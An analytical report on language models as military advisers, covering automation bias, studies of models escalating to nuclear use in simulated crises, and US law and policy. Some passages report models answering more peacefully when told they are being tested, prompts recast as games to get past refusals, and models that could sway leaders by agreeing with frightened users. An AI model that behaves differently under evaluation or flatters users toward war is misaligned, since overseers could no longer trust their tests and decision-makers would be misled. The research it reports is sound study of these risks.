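The ship's Aegis combat system recorded a climbing aircraft that was sending a civilian identification code, but crew members reported a descending F-14 fighter. They had reasons to expect an attack. An Iraqi aircraft had killed 37 sailors on another American ship, the *Stark*, the year before, and intelligence had warned of possible Iranian action around 4 July. The US Navy's investigation concluded that stress and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role, as crew members fitted what they saw to the attack they expected.

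When the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its crew misread good data more than they refused good advice. The ship's Aegis system measured the aircraft's altitude and received its civilian transponder code, but people had to work out what the aircraft was. One operator also picked up a military code, probably from a fighter on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The display gave altitude as a number and did not directly show whether it was rising, so someone had to compare successive readings during a gun battle. Kahn and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they present the case as algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected the system's correct identification of an airliner.

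In September 1983, Petrov dismissed a Soviet satellite alarm that had reported one American missile and then four more. He later said he doubted the report because a real attack would start with far more than five missiles, the system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed it. He also said he had not been certain. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently caused the false alarm.

Rough calculations support his reasoning. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, and the satellites detected every attack but gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000. An alarm would then mean an attack about 1% of the time. If only one attack in 20 would begin with so few missiles, while nearly all false alarms showed only a few, the chance would drop to about 0.05%. These figures are invented, but only extreme ones would make the alarm convincing.

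Other incidents show that neither humans nor machines should always have the last word, though Petrov's case alone might suggest that humans should, and the *Vincennes* that machines should. On the morning of 7 December 1941, two American radar operators in Hawaii saw a large group of aircraft approaching. The lieutenant who took their call thought they were American bombers due from California and told the operators not to worry. Like Petrov, he had new equipment and an innocent explanation, but the aircraft were Japanese and on their way to Pearl Harbor. Horowitz and Kahn recall that in 2003, errors by the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. The units involved had routinely relied on the automated settings.

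| | People went along with it | People went against it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's output was right | Ordinary days that nobody remembers | *Vincennes*, Pearl Harbor |
| Machine's output was wrong | Patriot accidents | Petrov |

Deciding whether to trust people or machines requires knowing how often each of these four outcomes occurs. Famous cases don't show this, because people remember disasters and narrow escapes and forget the thousands of times a crew correctly accepted a radar reading. The machines in these cases also did different jobs. Measuring an airliner's altitude is routine for a naval radar, whereas recognising a missile launch from space was a new and difficult task in 1983. The reliability of one output is therefore a poor guide to that of another, even within the same system.

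### Do training and experience cure automation bias?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain why cadets accepted wrong advice less often than civilians did, but they concede that their comparison can't prove it. The academy selects its students, so the two groups may have differed before any training. The researchers also surveyed the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had made many people familiar with AI's mistakes.

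The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right. The civilians got 52%, hardly better than guessing between two answers. Since the advice in the experiment was right only about half the time, a person who is usually right is better off ignoring it. The gap between the groups remained when Kahn and colleagues accounted for practice scores and AI background, which suggests that something else about the cadets mattered. AI background itself made no significant difference in that analysis, which counts against the idea that teaching officers about AI is what protects them.

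Experience may replace one error with another. In a controlled study, the National Intelligence University (2023) found that people who rated themselves as non-experts were more likely to accept an AI agent's recommendations when the recommendations looked different each time. Self-rated experts were more accurate when the AI explained itself better, but they engaged reluctantly with more sophisticated algorithms. This reluctance causes harm when the software is right, though it protects against the software's mistakes.

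Warnings alone probably achieve little. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) reports research in which people warned about a biased AI were no better at avoiding its effects. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) concludes that AI can counter bias, depending on its design and on the bias in question. In August 2025 the team tested 3,793 British and American adults on four common biases, including anchoring. Participants got either no AI advice, advice on request, advice by default, or advice that encouraged them to reflect.

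Good software makes training harder because users have less reason to check its advice. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people accept more wrong advice from a system that is always highly accurate than from one whose accuracy varies. The accurate system can still be the better choice. If a tool is right 99% of the time and its user never checks it, one decision in 100 will be wrong. If another is right 80% of the time and its user catches half the mistakes, ten in 100 will be wrong. But if an enemy learns how to fool the accurate tool, its user won't be looking for errors.

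A proper test of training would randomly assign officers to a course or to no course, then weeks later give them both right and wrong advice under a deadline. It would need to count how often they accept right advice as well as how often they reject wrong advice, because a course that taught officers to reject everything would get a perfect score on wrong advice alone.

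## Do language models advise escalation?

Officers can more easily learn when to distrust a language model if they know which way its advice tends to err. Since 2024, researchers have used simulated crises to test whether these models favour escalation. The models escalate in many tests, but how often depends so heavily on the role, the scenario and the wording that no single rate would apply to a real headquarters.

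### How researchers build the tests

Each test starts with a written scenario, such as a territorial dispute between two nuclear powers. The model may play a national leader, who decides, or an adviser, who recommends. It either picks from a menu of actions or answers in its own words. Menu choices are easy to score because researchers can rank the actions in advance, from a diplomatic protest to a nuclear strike. Free-text answers are closer to how staff use a chatbot, but someone has to judge how escalatory each one is.

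Researchers ask the same question many times because a model's answers are partly random. If a model recommends a strike in 10% of runs, there is a 12% chance that 20 runs will include no strike. Some tests continue for many turns so that a crisis can develop. But early moves shape later ones, so 20 turns of one game are weaker evidence than 20 separate games.

### From GPT-4 to the first targeting benchmark

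In the best-known early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make military and foreign policy decisions for invented nations. All five showed some escalation, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), although peaceful actions were more common. In rare cases, models used nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes the escalations in that study as sudden, with no reliable pattern. Unpredictable escalation is a worse fault in an adviser than steady aggression because users can't learn to correct for it.

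Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with more than 100 national-security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The experts and models broadly agreed on how to respond, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. Without human answers for comparison, it is hard to judge whether a model that recommends force in 30% of crises is aggressive or cautious. The models tested are now several generations old.

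Shrivastava and colleagues let models answer in free text and studied how much the answers differed. The models' decisions changed when the researchers reworded a question and when they asked the same question again.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) examines which targets models attack as well as how far they escalate. Drinkall ran 90 simulations in three regions of the world, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 acting for the countries involved. All three models chose civilian targets, violating the legal principle of distinction between civilian and military objects. Their breach rates ranged from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90, a nearly fourfold difference that a headquarters would miss if it compared models only on speed.

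In Drinkall's simulated wars, the score for expected civilian harm rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The models may have become more tolerant of harm, or the wars may have become more intense and offered fewer mild choices. Drinkall presents the work as a proof of concept and doesn't claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

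The most widely reported test came from King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each action had a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions.

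Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller weapons on military targets, in 95% of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. The models never chose any of the eight concessions available to them. Their mildest action, taken in about 7% of choices, was to return their forces to their positions before the crisis. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only 25% of the time. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne as calling the models "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold".

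The 95% figure may be too high. Payne counts every step valued at 450 or more as nuclear use, but two of those steps, at 850 and 950, are threats to destroy cities. A game in which a side made such a threat but used no nuclear weapons would therefore seem to count as nuclear use.

A rule about accidents also affected the results. Once a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the program had a 5 to 15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. A critique on the online forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that these accidents could only make an action more aggressive and happened 46 times. Actions reached all-out nuclear war three times in the tournament, twice because of the accident rule. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of those two cases and several tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out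 nuclear war. Payne explains this in his paper, but he also describes GPT-5.2 as "willing to reach 1000", which its choices don't support.

### What deadlines did

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve ended after 12 to 20 turns at the latest, and whoever held more territory at that point won. Leaving out games in which a model played itself, the results were:

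| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. The highest step it reached in a typical game rose from 175, moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900, which falls between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning. It reached the level that Payne counts as nuclear use in one of six open-ended games and in all eight with a deadline. In one game it held back for 18 turns, then chose several tactical nuclear strikes at the last moment.

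A deadline does not hurry a language model as it would an officer, because the model can do the same amount of computing either way. But the deadline does change the consequences of restraint. A side that is behind with 20 turns left can still recover, but on the last turn it will lose unless it does something drastic. GPT-5.2 may simply have responded to the rules. That would still be a concern in a headquarters, where a user might tell a model that a deadline is final when it is only politically convenient.

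However, Payne did not test the same story with and without a deadline. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers. The games with deadlines included one about the survival of a regime and one in which both sides read that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline from the story, but argues that each model behaved consistently across scenarios. His best evidence is probably a contest over mineral deposits, in which the stakes were economic loss rather than destruction, but GPT-5.2 still reached steps between 450 and 725. The study included only 21 games, so settling the question would take a better experiment.

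### Do the games invite escalation?

In Payne's game, the side that takes the more aggressive step gains territory, and a large enough lead wins. Making concessions therefore means losing, which may partly explain why no model made any. The scenario about an imminent attack encourages escalation more directly. Both sides are in the position that Schelling analysed, and they read that hesitation means annihilation and that success requires "decisive nuclear action", so a model that launches is following its briefing.

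Payne replies that the scenarios are deliberately artificial, and that models given the same instructions behaved very differently. When GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns in a scenario about alliances, neither side went further than announcing that it was considering using nuclear weapons. The rules therefore don't force every model to escalate, but they may still have made escalation much more common.

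Panda and Reddie (2026) object to calling such experiments wargames in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, because military wargames exist to study human judgement under pressure and a game between two models produces information only about models. Payne largely agrees, since he describes his subject as "machine psychology".

Panda and Reddie also suggest why models might escalate. Published work on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private. A model trained on public text would learn the exaggeration without the doubts. The explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie admit it is uncertain, and nobody can check it without access to the training data.

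A more basic objection is that leading a country differs from advising its leader. Payne's models acted as leaders trying to win, and no person could question their reasoning or reject their choices. He stresses that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. Other researchers don't always distinguish between the two roles. Park and colleagues, for example, cite simulations in which models play national leaders as a sign that such models could become important in decision support.

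### Models as advisers

In two studies from August 2026, researchers asked models for recommendations instead. Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, recommended what a real state should do. In the escalation scenarios, they could choose no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers made each of the nine nuclear-armed states the decision-maker in turn and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers across all the scenarios.

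Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22%. The answers agreed across all five runs for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. The researchers changed only the order of the options between runs, and a separate check found that order had little effect.

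An officer who asks such a model only once therefore can't tell whether it would give the same recommendation again. Asking several times helps, because disagreement between the answers is a warning sign. But consistent answers don't prove good judgement. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

The models' advice also depended on which country they were advising. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this a bias, because states do have different nuclear doctrines. A staff that uses a model to play the enemy needs to know whether the difference is accurate. If it only reflects North Korea's reputation, the staff would prepare for nuclear threats that are less likely than the model's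 answers imply.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a much more extreme task. The models advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest against an opponent without nuclear weapons. The instructions said that the country's leaders expected to win, that a launch would bring immediate victory and that the enemy could not retaliate, but didn't mention civilians. Touchent deliberately made launching the winning move to see whether a model would still hold back. Five of the nine models recommended launching in most runs, even when their side was already far ahead. Claude Opus 4.6 always held back in English unless its side was losing.

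### How much depends on the prompt

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these tests, with very different results:

| Test | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend a step for a real state | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a nuclear power | Level counted as nuclear use reached in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a nuclear power | Level counted as nuclear use reached in every game |
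| Touchent | Advise how to win against an enemy who can't retaliate | Launch recommended in 93 to 100% of runs, depending on the scenario and language |

The figures aren't directly comparable, because a long game gives the model many chances to cross the threshold and a single question gives it only one. Even so, the differences are large enough that calling GPT-5.2 either "escalatory" or "restrained" would be incomplete. A military buyer would have to test the model with the buyer's own instructions and documents.

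Small changes to the prompt, such as its language, can also change the advice. Touchent translated the prompt into other languages and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, when its side was comfortably ahead, recommended launching in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a follow-up, Touchent kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in. The launch rate was 93% when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts connect nuclear weapons more closely with their victims. A more practical lesson for a staff is that telling the model to write out its analysis in English raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, even though the facts of the crisis were the same.

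Framing doesn't always have such a large effect. Jensen and colleagues added one sentence saying that the state's survival was at stake and another raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This significantly increased nuclear recommendations for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which tests eight models in a dispute over Greenland, all of them escalated more after a prompt that primed them for coercion. Emphasising norms greatly reduced escalation. The study counts harsh words and economic pressure as escalation, so its results are weak evidence about the use of force.

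### Do models answer differently when told they are being tested?

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, examined whether testing a model changes the behaviour being measured. He had 20 models from 13 developers play a leader and rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they were to start a full-scale war. Some were newer than those in the other studies, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The chance of success, public support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost could each be low or high, giving 32 combinations. Every model rated each combination ten times normally and ten times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start.

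Across all 12,800 ratings, the sentence lowered average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3. Willingness fell for every model, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview it dropped from 26.8 to almost zero. The factor with the largest influence also changed, from the chance of success for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence to civilian victims for 12 of them with it. On average, the models mainly gave less weight to success and public support, which are reasons in favour of war, and did not clearly give more weight to civilians.

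The extra sentence in Chupilkin's experiment states the standard for judging the answer, so a model may treat it as an instruction to apply human values. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were being deceptive. His experiment shows that an official evaluation that announces its purpose could produce much more peaceful answers than officers would get later. Because the models were told the standard, the experiment doesn't show how they behave when they merely suspect a test.

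Tests could also make models look more aggressive than they would be in real use. Touchent presented the nuclear decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly. A model might recommend a launch when told it is playing a game but refuse during a real crisis. A military could check whether tests overstate or understate aggression by putting unlabelled test questions into ordinary staff work and comparing the answers with those from an announced evaluation.

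### How advice can be biased without recommending an attack

A model could push leaders towards war without recommending it, for example by agreeing with a frightened user. Suppose a minister who puts the chance of an enemy attack at 40% tells the model that he fears one is coming and asks for its assessment. If the model agrees with 90% of frightened users whether or not they are right, its agreement is not evidence of an attack. But if the minister mistakenly believes that it would agree in only 30% of cases where no attack was coming, he will triple the odds and raise his estimate to 67%. In the earlier example, striking first looks better above 60%, so the model's agreement would be enough to change his decision.

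Chupilkin cites research by Sharma and colleagues (2024) showing that language models adjust their answers to what a user believes, though that work was not about military crises. Jensen and colleagues came close to testing this effect, but their scenarios on arms control and on whether to build nuclear weapons always include a local official's opinion, so they can't measure its influence. A direct test would give a model the same intelligence from a calm user, a frightened user and one who states no opinion, then compare the probabilities it gives them.

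A model can also influence leaders by choosing which options to list. If it offers an air strike, a blockade and a cyberattack, a cautious cabinet may pick the blockade and believe it has shown restraint, although nobody suggested waiting or calling the other government. The models in Payne's experiment never chose any of the eight concessions available to them. A model with the same tendency might omit concessions when it writes the list itself, but the experiment did not test this.

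When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all their scenarios, the alternatives that models proposed usually combined listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A fixed list of options can therefore hide compromises that a model would otherwise suggest. Testing how a list written by a model affects a cabinet would require people to choose from such lists.

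False certainty about timing may be the hardest of these biases to notice, because it can look like ordinary intelligence. Leaders told that "the enemy will be ready on Thursday" have a reason to act on Wednesday, even if nobody has recommended an attack. If they knew that the evidence supported only a 20% chance of the enemy being ready by then, they might wait. Payne's prompt about an imminent attack includes this kind of claim, that the enemy "may launch within hours". His experiment tests how models respond to such a claim, not how often they would make one up.

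The models' forecasts in his games provide some evidence about the opposite error, false reassurance. Before each move, the models predicted their opponent's next action. GPT-5.2 underestimated that action by at least 200 points on the escalation scale in 11% of its forecasts, Gemini in 8% and Claude in 6%. In one game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's repeated false threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but predicted only another threat. GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning that turn, and the accident rule changed it to all-out war.

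## Who may decide, under law and policy?

If a commander orders a strike because a language model wrongly predicted the enemy's next move, the commander is still accountable for the strike. No treaty on warfare gives software the authority to decide, and none mentions AI advice. The law of armed conflict applies anyway, because states wrote it for anyone who plans or orders an attack, whatever the source of their information.

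### What the law asks of a commander

The most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty with more than 170 member states. The United States, Israel and Iran never ratified it, but its main rules are also customary law, which binds states outside the treaty.

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on military objectives, combatants, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. A building is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage. When planners doubt whether a school has a military use, the protocol requires them to presume it has none.

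Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose our brigade wants to destroy the bridge, and a program predicts eight civilian deaths by day and one at night. Even if both predictions are accurate, the program has no formula for converting deaths into military advantage, so the commander has to judge how much the bridge matters to the defence of the river.

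The two predictions also matter for precautions, duties that include choosing methods that reduce harm to civilians. If the brigade can wait until dark without losing much, the commander should wait. As a further precaution, everyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so a battery under fire may check less than a staff preparing a strike days ahead.

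An inquiry into the Minab case would have to ask whether the staff could feasibly have found the analyst's 2019 note. Better software can make the duty to make feasible checks stricter. Now that Maven can re-examine old intelligence, a commander who doesn't use this function will find it harder to argue that checking it wasn't feasible.

The law sets no minimum accuracy for AI advice. Even if Lavender was about 90% accurate, as Israeli officers said, that average doesn't show whether a particular man on its list is a lawful target. Someone has to judge that from the information reasonably available about him.

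Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be guilty of their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. A program is not a subordinate in this sense, but commanders are directly responsible for orders they give on its advice. They may also be liable for ignoring signs that officers are knowingly approving unlawful targets.

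These duties stay with people partly because a court can't try or punish a program. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual makes a similar point about weapons, that the rules on attacks impose obligations on persons. Keeping the duties with people also prevents commanders from using a machine's advice as a legal excuse.

A wrong AI recommendation may lead to deaths for which nobody is guilty of a crime. Most war crimes require intent or knowledge, and an officer who sincerely believed a false target report may have had neither. The state may still owe compensation if its forces broke the law, and the military can discipline people for carelessness.

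Another body of law governs whether a state may use force at all. The UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments, including those of the United States and Britain, hold that a state may also act first against an imminent attack. Others reject this. Even on the permissive view, leaders need good evidence that the attack is imminent and that nothing short of force would stop it. A program's estimate of a 60% chance of attack doesn't establish either point, even if striking first looks better at that probability in Schelling's calculation.

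### Directive 3000.09

The main US rule on autonomy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive binds the department's personnel, but the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

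It does not require a person to approve every shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Most such weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Exceptions include weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attacks.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the Pentagon had kept the phrase about human judgement unchanged from the 2012 version and missed a chance to clarify it. The vague wording has some use because it can cover both an officer who has seconds to defend a ship against missiles and one who may have days to plan a raid. But it also lets the Pentagon decide for itself what is appropriate, and gives outsiders no standard for showing that it decided badly.

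Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive leaves out AI decision support systems, including those that recommend targets or rank courses of action. The text largely supports them, since it excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". However, its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that point out possible targets to an operator, prioritize selected targets or time the firing. The directive therefore covers a missile launcher with a built-in ranking of targets, but probably not the same ranking shown on a map at headquarters. It does not cover a program that advises the brigade to counterattack at 06:00.

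Extending the directive to all advice would not automatically add much scrutiny. If the Pentagon decided that a targeting map was part of a weapon system, the combination would probably count as semi-autonomous, because a person still selects the targets. Weapons that are only semi-autonomous don't need the senior review.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that the Pentagon name one accountable person for each engagement that involves AI recommendations, and that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of targeting. The software would keep readable records of its reasoning. Lawyers would review decision support systems as a "means or method of warfare". Additional Protocol I already requires states to review any new means or method before adopting it.

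Reviewing 1,000 targets a day, with ten minutes spent on each at three stages, would take 500 hours of staff time, or more than 60 people working eight-hour shifts. A large headquarters could manage that, but it would lose some of the speed it bought the software for. A bigger problem is that the proposal's main duties concern targets and engagements. Advice on when a war is likely to start, or when to start an offensive, would still be subject to legal review and record-keeping, but no specific person would be accountable for it.

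### The revisions of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine but did not publish it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes a passage making commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" in their area regardless of any automated tool. The passage covers the planning software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight.

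A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may well describe current practice, but a new chapter on the future shows that military planners expect a move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

President Trump issued a broader order on 5 June, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a critical notice from the US privacy organisation EPIC. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The update was due by 3 September, but no revised version appears to be public.

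The memorandum covers all AI in national security, including AI that gives advice. Agencies must ensure that their systems are reliable and controllable and operate within the law. Commanders "remain responsible and accountable", but in context that clause concerns free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy, and it does not specify who answers for a mistaken forecast of an attack. The memorandum is a presidential order, so it binds US agencies until a president changes it, but it gives nobody a right to sue.

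The Pentagon's principles of responsible AI are weaker still. They come from a 2021 memo that encourages testing, oversight and monitoring. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the more than 300 military AI projects, including tools for tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from four of the ten said their project's requirements did not match the principles. Officials from three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But the division that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, so the problem probably extends beyond those ten.

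### Human control of nuclear weapons

In section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. The section sets no penalties, and it concerns how an order is carried out. Software could still produce a false warning like the one Petrov dismissed, and a president could order a launch because of it.

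The Biden administration's October 2024 framework, which accompanied National Security Memorandum 25, prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing or executing the president's nuclear decisions. Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinded Memorandum 25 and its "associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework. The new memorandum provides for a classified annex, so a secret rule may have replaced the public one.

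Section 1533 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework could matter more to decision support than rules on autonomous weapons do, because it could apply to a model that writes plans or warnings.

By early autumn 2026, Congress had not finalised the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, section 917 of the Senate committee's version would authorise a separate command to run robotic and autonomous systems. The section would not change who may act on AI advice.

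Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the best-known international statement on this subject in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement has political value because it was the first time China had said this jointly with the United States. It is not a treaty, and neither side agreed to inspections or defined "human control".

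Two years earlier, the United States, Britain and France had promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. This promise is broader than the one in Lima because it includes the information that reaches a leader. It is still easy to satisfy formally, since a tired analyst reading an automatic alert before passing it on arguably counts as human involvement.

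### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers can also limit how a military uses AI, through contracts or by training a model to refuse some requests. Such limits caused the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over Claude in early 2026.

Anthropic wanted to prohibit the use of its model for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose. In its view, the law and the chain of command should set the limits on military operations, and a supplier should not have a veto.

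Anthropic's two limits would have allowed Claude to advise a commander on targets or timing, as long as a person made the decision. The two sides disagreed about autonomous weapons and surveillance, and about whether a company may set conditions at all.

In March the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The designations allowed the government to keep contractors from using Anthropic's products. Anthropic challenged them in two courts, which reached opposite results.

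In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the first designation was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her finding that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no articulable reason to believe the company would sabotage its model.

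On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised by contract. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". In the majority's view, this statute concerns what Anthropic does, whatever its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the law treats a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

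The majority's concern is serious for any headquarters that relies on a model. If staff have built their plans around it, a refusal in the middle of a battle could delay them when they have no time to spare. But an open restriction is much easier to prepare for than secret sabotage, because the buyer can test for it or choose another model for the restricted tasks. According to the law firm's analysis, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court relied instead on Anthropic's control over training, its theoretical ability to supply updates, and some past refusals that the company had since resolved. Other AI suppliers also train and update their models, so the same reasoning could apply to them if they insist on limits too.

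In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in the blog post *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the company says the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions.

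The request was still open on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because that court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for that forecast, particularly since full-court rehearings are rare. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The September ruling doesn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

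The June memorandum made the Pentagon's side of the argument general policy. Agencies must use contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, prevent its use or materially change it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. The Council on Foreign Relations, introducing an assessment by Nguyen and Horowitz, notes that the memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. Because suppliers are also restricted, commanders and their civilian superiors have to provide most of the control themselves.

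### What other governments and institutions say about advice

Governments and campaigners describe the human role in the use of force with several phrases, including "meaningful human control", "effective human control" and "appropriate human judgment", according to Just Security, a US law and policy site. According to an article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, Australia's partners use three different policy formulations, but the same law underlies them all. An allied headquarters can therefore follow a common legal standard even if its members disagree about the wording.

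The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation with a special role under the Geneva Conventions, has called since 2021 for new binding rules on autonomous weapons, including bans on those that are unpredictable and those that target people. It has not asked for a ban on decision-support software. It accepts that such software can help planners protect civilians, for instance by showing where they are, but insists that people make the legal judgements and have enough time to do so.

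NATO and Britain also cover AI advice under broader policies on military AI. NATO's six principles of 2021, which include lawfulness, accountability and traceability, apply to any military use of AI. Britain's defence ministry adopted detailed rules for AI in November 2024, which cover planning assistants as well as drones. They require officials to assign responsibility for a system and manage its risks, so they have more practical force than a declaration.

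China said in a 2021 position paper that weapons must remain under human control. A year later, it proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. To fall under the ban, a weapon must, among other things, be impossible to stop once it has started. Software that only gives advice cannot meet that definition, so China's public position barely restricts it, apart from the general principle that states should develop military AI prudently.

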